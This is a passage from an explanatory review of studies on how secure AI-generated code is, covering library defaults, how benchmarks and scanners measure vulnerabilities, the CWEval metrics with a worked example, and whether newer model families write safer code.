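Doing more security work does not seem to be enough. When Wang and colleagues counted security tests of any kind, including those unrelated to the flaw in question, GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions with such tests were slightly less likely to be secure (a correlation of −0.194), perhaps because difficult tasks prompt more testing. Hints that named the type of flaw barely helped, while a detailed hint with attack inputs and the expected safe behaviour helped more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working out how a known type of flaw threatens the specific code. That fits the weak effect of general security instructions, although the detailed hint comes close to giving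 away the answer.

### Defaults of libraries

Some flaws depend heavily on which library (ready-made code for common jobs) a program uses. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models write short functions in five programming languages. The requests never mentioned security, and the researchers tested the generated code with attack inputs. When tested for faulty digital signature checks (CWE-347), 73% of the working Go samples and 71% of the working C samples were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python samples.

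Many websites give a logged-in user a signed token and check the signature whenever the token comes back. The token names the algorithm used to sign it. The insecure programs check the signature with the right key but accept any algorithm in the HMAC family, so the sender can choose the algorithm when the program should. The Python library won't decode a token unless the program lists the algorithms it accepts, so almost every Python sample contains `algorithms=["HS256"]`. The model can avoid the flaw here just by writing code that runs.

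Python is not always safer. Programs often read settings from files in the YAML format, and an unsafe loader can let a malicious file run code. Here, 80% of the working Python samples were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript samples. The JavaScript library is safe by default, but the Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which most samples used. About one in five Python samples called the safe function `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of them passed.

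Models can write less secure code when they have a ready-made function or example to reuse than when they have neither. A program that unpacks an archive should check that no file ends up outside the intended folder. Python samples called an unpacking function without its safety filter, and C and C++ samples copied an unchecked example from the prompt. Go samples had no such function or example, and most included their own check.

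Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path that the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. Their results for some flaw types come from only one or two tasks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a language as a whole. The effect of defaults is also hard to separate from the effect of imitating public code. If a library requires programmers to name an algorithm, most of the public code that uses it will name one, and models will learn from that code. Either way, changing a default could prevent flaws in the output of many models at once.

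### Whether models recognise their own flaws

Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 programs that the models themselves had written. The researchers had already used a tool to prove each program vulnerable by finding an input that triggers the flaw. The models identified 70 of the programs (79%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it while writing code. However, the review included no secure programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

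Researchers can also ask a model how likely its code is to be secure and compare the answer with test results. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure will be secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined 36,000 samples from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 Python tasks. All three models were overconfident. Between 12% and 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, but its average confidence was about 46 percentage points higher.

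That gap is partly an artefact, because Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code worked but counted a program as secure only if it did. Most of GPT-4o-mini's programs did not work. Counting only those that did lowers its calibration error (the average distance between stated confidence and actual results) from 0.46 to 0.29, which is still large. The paper's tables also give conflicting figures, about 34% and 17% for the same tasks, for how often GPT-4o-mini gave at least 80% confidence to a program that failed.

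Calibration was worse on patches for known vulnerabilities in real projects, where 83% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts failed despite a confidence of at least 80%. But many patches did not build, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute 82% of the increase in this model's calibration error to such failures. Much of its overconfidence was therefore about whether the code would run. All three models tested are also small or fairly old.

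*SPLASH* (2026) claims that the knowledge needed to spot a flaw is present but inactive while a model writes code, and that asking for a security review activates it. In the paper's method, a model reads a finished program under two prompts, one asking for a security review and one for a style review. The method then compares how likely the model is to copy each token under the two prompts. Where copying is less likely under the security prompt, the code may contain a flaw. The paper also argues that a model can't review code while writing it.

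Newer reasoning models often draft and review a program in a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 173 tasks. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 13% and 61% of the working programs failed security tests. Even when the reasoning contained words such as "secure" or "vulnerability", the failure rate ranged from 5% to 61%. The reasoning behind secure programs usually contained such words at least as often as the reasoning behind insecure ones, but a word search can't determine whether the model considered the relevant danger.

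In one case, Han and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, the model identified `#` and `?` as characters that must not appear in the prefix. It then drafted a check that tested only for slashes and empty input, reviewed the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it unchanged. If an attacker entered `evil.com#` as the prefix, everything after the `#` would no longer count as part of the site's name, and the program would contact the attacker's site instead of the trusted one. When the researchers' software interrupted the reasoning to warn about the flawed check, the model fixed the check before answering.

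## How the security of generated code is measured

Every failure rate in the previous section depends on a person or program deciding whether code is secure. Different ways of deciding can give very different answers for the same code, so a figure like "40% vulnerable" means little to a reader who doesn't know how the researchers counted. Most methods since 2021 were designed to fix a flaw in an earlier one. Nearly all the early work dealt with the simplest case, a single function or file.

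### Scanning Copilot's suggestions

The first systematic study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, appeared in August 2021, when Copilot was still a technical preview. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program in which an obvious way to complete the code could introduce one particular type of flaw. In one scenario, for example, the missing code is a function that removes an email address from a database, and the risk is SQL injection.

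The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions per scenario and discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile. They checked most of the rest with CodeQL, a scanner from GitHub. CodeQL turns source code into a database and runs queries on it, for example to find user input that ends up in the text of an SQL query. Where CodeQL could not test for a flaw, they inspected the programs themselves.

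| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and Python, 18 types of flaw | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one SQL request | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Verilog, a language for designing hardware | 18 | 198 | 28% |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | about 40% |

The 40% became the best-known number in the field. Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a flaw was likely, so the figure does not mean that 40% of everything Copilot wrote was vulnerable. But they counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the flaw its scenario targeted, so a login page that leaked passwords would count as secure in a scenario about SQL injection.

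In the SQL tests, the number of vulnerable programs depended heavily on the prompt. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers added a safe database function to the file, none of 18 were, and when they added a vulnerable one, 17 of 18 were, a difference too large to be luck. This supports the prediction by Chen and colleagues that insecure code in a prompt leads to more of it, at least for SQL injection. Trivial changes also affected the result. Naming a well-known Python programmer as the file's author gave 4 vulnerable programs out of 25, while naming Pearce gave 11 out of 24, though a difference of that size may be partly luck.

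In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python scenarios on a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Some of the change was probably real, because GitHub had meanwhile added a filter for common insecure patterns such as hard-coded passwords. But the improvement was uneven, and on one request to read YAML data, the vulnerable share rose from 5 of 19 programs to 17 of 22.

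The two studies also measured vulnerabilities differently. Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer version of CodeQL that could no longer run some of the original queries, which they give as one reason why hard-coded passwords disappeared from the results. For password storage, Pearce and colleagues had counted weak hashing methods such as MD5 as a vulnerability, while Majdinasab and colleagues considered the strength of the method irrelevant. The number of programs counted as vulnerable in the password-storage scenarios fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. Without those scenarios, the overall share of vulnerable programs falls only from about a third to 30%.

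### What scanners miss

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, compared scanners with human inspection. They collected 130 Python prompts covering 75 types of flaw, gave them to Copilot, and looked for the targeted flaw in each result. CodeQL found it in 18.46% of the programs and Bandit, a free scanner for Python, in 10.77%. Manual inspection found it in 73.84%. If the inspectors were right, a study that relied on CodeQL alone would have reported about a quarter of the flawed programs. CodeQL also had an advantage, because 36 of the prompts came from examples in its documentation.

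Many flaws are omissions, such as a missing permission check, and *SPLASH* points out that these often leave no pattern for a rule to match. A scanner is likely to flag `login_joined`, but it may find no suspicious line that reveals the plain-text passwords in `login_params`.

The problem persists with newer scanners and models. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested three models on SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with both functional and security tests. Depending on the model, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed a security test. The scanners Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs.

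Scanners also raise false alarms. RiskyPy, another set of tasks, includes only tasks where a scanner flagged a model's solution. The two scanners caught at least 80% of the insecure programs, but only because they flagged most programs. According to an AI judge, between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were safe. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security scanners, and the developers of only 11.8% claimed that their tool had found even one vulnerability that an attacker could exploit.

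Scanners check for different things, so their scores can differ widely. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three of them on GPT-4o's solutions to the same 1,140 tasks. CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%. A scanner may still rank models correctly when its percentages are wrong. In the SecurityEval test, CodeQL, Bandit and the human inspectors all rated Copilot slightly worse than a model called InCoder. But Dai and colleagues found cases where one scanner reported that a security method had helped and another that it had done harm.

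A scanner is an especially poor measure of security when someone has already used it to improve the code. Lunghi and colleagues gave models scanner warnings and compared the resulting code with code generated without them. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and raised no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The share that worked and were secure according to the AI judge rose significantly in only two.

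Researchers still use scanners because they take few resources to run and produce the same results every time. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) relies on CodeQL but describes its score as a proxy for security, not a guarantee.

### A detector with a measured error rate

A scanner's mistakes are less misleading when its error rate is known. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes CyberSecEval, a much larger test that Meta released in December 2023. The test uses its own scanner, which has 189 rules for 50 types of flaw in eight programming languages.

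The scanner finds test cases by searching open-source projects for insecure code. In an autocompletion test, the model sees the ten lines before the insecure code and continues from there. In an instruction test, another model first turns the code into a request in English, which the tested model then answers. The scanner checks whether the tested model repeats the insecure practice. Seven models from Meta and OpenAI did so 30% of the time on average.

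To check the scanner, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 programs per language by hand. Of the programs the scanner flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79% of the insecure programs (its recall).

These two figures allow a rough correction of the reported rate. If the scanner flags 300 of 1,000 programs, about 288 of them are really insecure. Those 288 are 79% of all the insecure programs, so the total is about 365. A reported rate of 30% therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 36%.

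The recall of 79% can't be fairly compared with CodeQL's lower result on SecurityEval, because CyberSecEval uses the same scanner to find the tests and to mark the answers. A type of flaw that none of the scanner's rules describe never gets into the tests, so it can hardly lower the recall. The correction above covers errors within this set of tests but gives little information about flaws outside it.

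### Models as judges

A language model can read a program much as a human reviewer does, so it might notice a missing check that a scanner would overlook. Dai and colleagues tried this with two models and compared their verdicts, and those of the three scanners, with manual labels. The text gives the sample size as 44, but the results add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable:

| Judge | Vulnerable programs caught, of 21 | Safe programs wrongly flagged, of 21 |
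|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

In this sample, 50% of the programs were actually vulnerable, but a study using CodeQL would have reported 5%, and one using Qwen would have reported 90%. Llama flagged every program, so its results did not distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones. Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive information through its logs, although the program did not log anything.

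Those models date from 2024, and a newer judge did better. For RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and had two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, label 50 programs independently. GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. The engineers agreed with each other on only 66%. Given how often each called a program secure, the two engineers would have agreed on about 47% by chance.

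The disagreement was mostly about strictness. One engineer rated 30 of the 50 programs secure and the other only 17. Where the two agreed, GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict 85% of the time. By this test, the judge was about as good as a human. But the test also shows that "secure" is partly a matter of opinion, even among people who do this work, which limits the reliability of any AI judge's error rate calculated from human labels.

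Some studies combine the two approaches. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, looked for 12 types of flaw and found that CodeQL's existing queries detected no instances of six of them. They used GPT-4o for those six. This covers more types of flaw, but the counts for different types come from tools with different error rates, so comparing the counts is risky.

### The program that does nothing

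All these methods ask only whether code is secure, and there is a very easy way to write secure code:

```python
def login_never(db, name, password):
    return False
```

This function locks out every legitimate user, but nobody can break into a site through it. It contains nothing for a scanner to flag, and it passes the injection test that `login_joined` fails.

Dai and colleagues asked a model to write a program that creates files with random numbers in them. Its first version worked but had a path traversal flaw. They then applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model towards secure code, and the new version contained only the import lines and the opening of the function. This incomplete version counts as a success if only security is measured.

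Studies used to measure function on one set of tasks and security on another, so they could not show how many programs were both correct and secure. When Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs, some apparent improvements turned out to be losses. For GPT-3.5 with a method called PromSec, the share of programs that the scanner Bandit classified as secure rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed every functional test without a warning from any of three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

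Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked either. If Copilot updated a database record when the task was to delete it, the program could still count as secure. Bhatt and colleagues recognized this problem and added to CyberSecEval a quality score that measures how closely the model's text resembles the original code. This is a weak substitute for running the program, since two correct programs can look quite different.

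A more serious problem with the quality score is that the original code contains the insecure practice, so a model that copies it exactly gets the best possible score but fails the security test. Bhatt and colleagues reported that models with higher quality scores tended to write less secure code, and suggested that better models learn insecure practices more thoroughly. They may be right, but the scoring method alone would produce some of that pattern.

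### CWEval, step by step

CWEval is a benchmark that runs every program twice, once to see whether it works and once to attack it. It has 119 tasks covering 31 types of flaw in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues, whose results on library defaults came from this benchmark, used it as follows:

1. The model receives an unfinished source file with a function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The task involves a security risk, but the prompt doesn't mention security.
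2. The model writes the body of the function. The researchers collect 100 attempts, or samples, for each task.
3. A functional test checks whether each sample does what the comment describes.
4. A security test runs the sample on an input designed to trigger the targeted flaw.
5. The software records the two results separately.

If the login function were a CWEval task, `login_params` would pass both tests, `login_joined` would pass only the functional test, and `login_never` would pass only the security test. Each task comes with two reference solutions, one that passes both tests and one that passes only the functional test. These solutions show that a secure solution exists and that the security test can distinguish it from an insecure one.

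Testing code with attacks has an advantage over using a scanner, because a sample fails when an attack works, whatever the code looks like. But somebody has to write a suitable attack for each task, whereas CyberSecEval can produce new tests automatically.

### The metrics, with a worked example

The metrics extend the method that Chen and colleagues used to estimate how likely Codex was to succeed at least once in k attempts. For one task, let n be the number of samples, p the number that pass the functional test, and b the number that pass both tests. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

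```text
func@k     = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

functionality-security gap at k = func@k − func-sec@k
conditional vulnerability rate  = (p − b) / p
```

The fraction in the first line is the probability that k samples drawn at random all fail the functional test. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one works. The second line gives the probability that at least one sample both works and is secure. For a whole benchmark, researchers average func@k and func-sec@k over the tasks. For the conditional rate, they first add up p and b over a group of tasks, such as all those in one language.

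Suppose a model produces 100 samples for a task, 80 work, and 50 of those 80 are also secure. For a single attempt, func@1 is 0.80 and func-sec@1 is 0.50, so the gap is 0.30.

With two attempts, there are C(100, 2) = 4,950 possible pairs of samples. Neither sample works in C(20, 2) = 190 of them, so func@2 is 1 − 190/4,950, or about 0.96. Neither sample is both working and secure in C(50, 2) = 1,225 pairs, so func-sec@2 is 1 − 1,225/4,950, or about 0.75. The gap between the two scores is now about 0.21. The conditional vulnerability rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, and does not depend on k.

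| Metric | Value | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| func@1 | 0.80 | How often the first answer works |
| func-sec@1 | 0.50 | How often the first answer works and resists the attack |
| Gap at k = 1 | 0.30 | How often the first answer works but has the security hole |
| Gap at k = 2 | 0.21 | How often two answers include a working one but no secure one |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 37.5% | How likely an answer is to be insecure once it has passed the functional test |

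The last number matters most to someone who tests only whether code works. Functional testing removes the 20 failures, and 37.5% of the code that passes is insecure.

Asking for more attempts does not help that developer. With ten attempts at this task, the gap is below 0.001, because at least one of the ten is almost certain to be working and secure. But a functional test doesn't show which working samples are secure. If the developer picks one of them at random, the chance that it is insecure is still 37.5%. The gap for large k describes what a developer could achieve with a good security test, or what the model is capable of.

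It can also distinguish a model that is sometimes insecure on every task from one that is always insecure on certain tasks. For example, one model might get the result above on every task, while another always writes secure code on 70% of tasks and working but insecure code on the other 30%. Both have a gap of 0.30 at k = 1. At k = 50, the first model's gap is almost zero, while the second's is still 0.30. Trying again might help with the first model, but it wouldn't help with the second on the tasks where its code is always insecure.

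The gap between func@k and func-sec@k can be small even when much of a model's working code is insecure. If only 20 of 100 samples work and 10 of those are secure, the gap at k = 1 is 0.10, although half of the working code is insecure. The gap can also narrow because a model gets worse at programming, so func@k and func-sec@k should be reported beside it, as Santos de Moura and colleagues do.

When the conditional rate is pooled across tasks, tasks with more working samples count for more, and a task with no working samples does not count at all. Suppose all 100 samples for one task work and 10 of them are insecure, while only 10 samples for another task work and all 10 are insecure. The rates for the separate tasks are 10% and 100%, but the pooled rate is 20/110, or about 18%.

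These metrics treat a program that fails one functional test like one that fails them all. Dai and colleagues consider that too strict, because a programmer can often repair a nearly finished program. Their alternative, SAFE, gives an insecure program 0. A secure program's score rises with r, the share of functional tests it passes, according to the formula (e^r − 1)/(e − 1). A secure program that passes half its tests scores about 0.38. `login_never` would also get some credit, because it correctly rejects a wrong password. For a developer who wants to use the code as it is, func-sec@1 is more relevant.

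### How far the results carry over

Passing CWEval's security test means only that one kind of attack failed. A test this narrow can miss many other flaws. Morkonda and colleagues checked 567 programs from seven AI tools for all 12 types of flaw, whichever type the prompt targeted. They found 995 flaws, and depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of programs had at least one. The most common type was exposure of sensitive information, with 381 flaws, mostly from prompts that targeted a different type. The usual cause was a web program that left debugging mode on.

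That study also shows that the count depends on what one considers a flaw. Debugging mode is harmless on a programmer's own computer but dangerous on a public server, and one cannot tell from a short program where it will run. A program that passes the functional tests may also still be wrong in cases that nobody tested, so Santos de Moura and colleagues call such a program "functionally plausible".

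Models may also have seen the tasks during training. Siddiq and Santos took 81 of SecurityEval's 130 prompts from public scanner documentation and the CWE list, and Dai and colleagues give possible leakage as one reason for not using the dataset. It is hard to say which way leakage would bias a score, because such documentation often shows an insecure example next to a secure one. If CWEval's secure reference solutions have leaked into training data, newer models would be the most likely to benefit, and their apparent progress over older models could come from memorization.

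The requests may also differ from those of real users. Morkonda and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not describe the larger application, and that real developers may ask follow-up questions. Some prompts already include part of the solution. For example, all the prompts about storing passwords specify hashing. In CWEval, the prompt lists libraries, and the choice of library can determine whether the code is secure.

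Benchmark makers choose tasks where security is at stake, unlike in much ordinary programming, so a gap of 0.30 on CWEval does not mean that 30% of all the code a model writes works but is insecure. The gap also doesn't measure flaws that arise between functions, such as a page that never calls the login check. Finding those flaws requires testing larger programs, as BaxBench does by attacking complete server applications and SusVibes does by using real projects.

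## Whether newer models write safer code

By autumn 2026, published studies disagreed about whether newer models write safer code. One conclusion was that models had become far better at programming, but the security of their code had stopped improving. The other was that security had improved in every model family tested, although none had closed the functionality-security gap. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different flaws, programming languages and models.

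### Veracode's rounds

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has tested new models in several rounds since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws. The flaws are SQL injection, weak encryption algorithms, cross-site scripting (a web page includes one visitor's text in a form that other visitors' browsers run as code) and log injection (a user's text forges entries in a log file). Each task asks the model to complete a function from a comment that doesn't mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool.

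Veracode's initial report, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), covered more than 100 models and found flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the pass rate at still 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July. Meanwhile, the share of code with correct syntax had risen from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95%.

In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average score of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the lead with 73%. Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, so the best score rose by one percentage point in a year, less than one task out of 80. The 2026 announcement instead gives the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July.

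The six-point rise in the average is harder to interpret because Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, as Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Part of the rise may reflect a stronger selection of models.

Another study suggests that security lags behind functionality. Ilya Kabanov gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 200 tasks from CyberSecEval and SusVibes. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the targeted flaw. This gap is large, but Lagonsin gives no combined figure for the earlier models, so the results don't show whether it has grown. Checkmarx, which also sells code-security products, funded the study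 and says it did not design the tests.

### Following model families

A more direct way to measure progress is to give successive models from one developer the same tasks. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) did this with four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, collecting ten samples per CWEval task.

The gap narrowed significantly for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only one of the three model families whose weights anyone can download. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that GPT's gap for a single attempt fell from 0.360 to 0.144. The slogan in the paper's title is therefore more pessimistic than the results for GPT and Claude.

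Santos de Moura and colleagues used the same benchmark for 32 models from seven families, five of them with open weights. They chose three successive flagship models per family and added smaller or cheaper "compact" models where these existed. In all, they tested 380,800 programs. The table shows how much the gap changed between a family's first flagship and its newest:

| Family | First and newest flagship | Change in gap, 1 attempt | Change in gap, 50 attempts |
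|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.175 | −0.148 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.027 (not significant) | −0.107 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −0.094 | −0.160 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −0.056 | −0.085 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −0.050 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −0.037 | not significant |

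The gap narrowed significantly in every model family on at least one of the two measures. This is a lenient standard, because 14 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold could easily produce one false positive. But the gap for a single attempt narrowed in all seven families, and the share of code that was both working and secure rose in each of them.

For one attempt, the remaining gap between the share of code that works and the share that is also secure ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's models improved a great deal, although their gap hardly changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's code worked 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94%. Subtracting the gaps shows that the share that was also secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The insecure share of Gemini's working code therefore fell from about 44% to 30%, which lowered the risk for someone who uses only code that works.

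Two quite different tests suggest that OpenAI made a large gain with GPT-5 and only small ones afterwards. GPT-5, its middle flagship, had a gap about 0.205 smaller than GPT-4o's, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further. Veracode's scores also changed little after GPT-5, which scored 70% in 2025, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5 in July 2026 and 73% for GPT-6-Sol in October. Someone who began tracking these models in late 2025 could reasonably conclude that progress had stalled.

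The sizes of the changes are not a fair way to rank developers. OpenAI's three flagships span more than two years, while MiniMax's span less than six months. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also answer without reasoning first, unlike their successors. Veracode found in July that reasoning models averaged 56% and others 51%, so reasoning may explain some of the progress. It can't be the only cause, because DeepSeek narrowed its gap with three models that did not reason in these tests.

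### Open and compact models

Cannavale and colleagues' results suggested that models with open weights were falling behind proprietary ones. That pattern disappears when more families are compared. DeepSeek narrowed its gap about as much as OpenAI when given 50 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is close to the 0.296 that Cannavale and colleagues measured for Llama 4 Scout. Llama was probably a poor representative of open models. The one exception among the individual flaws is checking digital signatures, where all the proprietary families improved and no open family made a comparable gain.

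The evidence is less reassuring for smaller models. *CWEval* (2025) reported that the compact versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closer to the larger versions on function than on security. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared compact and flagship models 22 times and found no significant difference in 13 of the comparisons. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap between function and security.

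The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap for one attempt is 0.048 smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, writes working code nearly as often as V4 Pro but secure code less often. A developer who tested only whether the cheaper model's code worked would miss the difference in security.

### Upgrades that make code less secure

Progress within a model family is uneven. The middle flagships of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than their predecessors with 50 attempts per task, but not with one. This suggests that there were more tasks for which they produced no secure solution in 50 attempts. The gaps narrowed again in the newest flagships. Among the compact models, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 types of flaw with the highest failure rates.

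One regression has an identifiable cause. Some tasks ask for a function that searches a text for something the caller supplies. Older models used a plain text search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the search term as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. In simplified form, the two versions look like this:

```python
import re

def find_plain(text, pattern):
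    return pattern in text

def find_regex(text, pattern):
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

`find_regex` can do more, such as search for any four digits in a row. But an attacker can keep the server busy for a long time with a single short request, such as the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of thirty a's followed by a b. The pattern matches groups of a's that continue to the end of the text. The b makes a match impossible, but Python tries the possible ways of dividing the a's into groups before the search fails. There are more than 500 million ways to divide thirty a's, and each additional a doubles the number.

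This flaw, uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), is a small example of greater ability creating a new weakness. The newer code is more general, which gives an attacker something to control. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether training favours such constructions.

Other regressions are harder to explain. Code from OpenAI's newest models sometimes reads memory outside the intended area, which GPT-4o's working code never did in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow and the unsafe evaluation of user input as code, but both returned with Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's newest models load untrusted data unsafely in almost every working sample. Some flaws were tested with so few tasks that a regression may concern one particular function more than a whole type of flaw. Still, developers can't assume that a newer model's code will be as secure as the old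 model's. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise repeating security checks after every change of model.

### Log injection

Some flaws have hardly improved at all. Suppose a website records each failed login:

```python
def log_failure(log, name):
    log.write(f"Login failed for {name}\n")
```

An attacker can enter a name that contains a line break followed by `Login succeeded for alice`. The log then has a second line that looks genuine and could mislead anyone investigating a break-in. Removing line breaks from `name` before logging it prevents this.

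In the 32-model study, almost all working samples from nearly every model were vulnerable to log injection, in every language. Cannavale and colleagues found the same. HTTP response splitting, a related flaw in which line breaks let an attacker add headers or content to a web server's reply, is almost as persistent. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working samples, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept only part of that improvement.

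Veracode's explanation is that models are bad at tracing a user's text through many lines or files to see that it ends up in a log. That is a real difficulty in a large program. But models also fail in CWEval, where the task is a single function and there is hardly anything to trace. The insecure Python samples write the incoming message to the log unchanged.

In these short tasks, models more likely fail because they don't treat line breaks as dangerous. Public code may rarely remove line breaks from log messages, and the code of a function like `log_failure` doesn't show whether its caller has already removed them. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that the models don't fail for lack of ability, because the secure version needs only one more step. They suggest adding examples of both flaws to the training data.

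### Why the averages disagree

Veracode's average depends heavily on the choice of flaws. Log injection accounts for 20 of its 80 tasks but is only one of 31 types of flaw in CWEval. A model that passed 12.6% of the log injection tasks and all the other Veracode tasks would score 78%.

The programming language also affects the results. Java makes up a quarter of Veracode's tasks. Its pass rate was 29% in spring and 31% in October, while the rates for the other languages were between 57% and 64% in both rounds. Veracode suspects that models imitate old Java code. CWEval includes neither Java nor C#, so the two tests share only Python and JavaScript.

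The pass rates by flaw, which Veracode published for spring and July and Vonk reports for October, seem to show almost no progress:

| Flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

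The last two rows should agree, because each flaw has the same number of tasks. Vonk noticed the discrepancy in the October figures and suggested that Veracode might weight the flaws differently. The July report contains some evidence for a different explanation. Models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, but the published average was 56%. Combining averages of 51% and 52% cannot give 56%, so these averages must cover different sets of models.

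Probably the published average covers the newest models, while the breakdowns pool them with models from earlier rounds. Vonk's own check supports half of this, since the 18 scores on the October leaderboard average 62.1%. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by spring. Suppose the October breakdown pools 160 older models with 18 new ones. For the pooled rate on cross-site scripting to rise from 15% to 18%, the new models would have to pass about 45% of those tasks:

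```text
(178 × 18 − 160 × 15) / 18 ≈ 45
```

The same calculation gives the new models about 18% on log injection, 90% on SQL injection and 91% on encryption. The mean of the four is 61%, close to the published 62%. Rounding in the published figures could shift each estimate by several points, and the one for cross-site scripting by almost ten. Pooling also can't fully explain the figures, because the October averages by language are about 2.5 points higher than those by flaw. But if the guess is roughly right, there has been a large recent improvement in cross-site scripting that the breakdown doesn't show because it includes old models' results.

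A simpler calculation also suggests that the best models have improved on at least one difficult flaw. Even if a model with an overall score of 73% passed every task on SQL injection and encryption, it would have to average 46% on the two difficult flaws, log injection and cross-site scripting. If it passed only 12.6% on log injection, it would need about 79% on cross-site scripting. So, assuming the October round kept 20 tasks per flaw, the leading models must do far better on at least one difficult flaw than the rates in the table.

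The 32-model study shows a similar split. OpenAI's newest flagship never left cross-site scripting vulnerabilities in its working code, and DeepSeek's and MiniMax's newest flagships greatly reduced them. Qwen's newest models still had them in every working sample. An average across all these models would be a middling rate that is accurate for hardly any of them.

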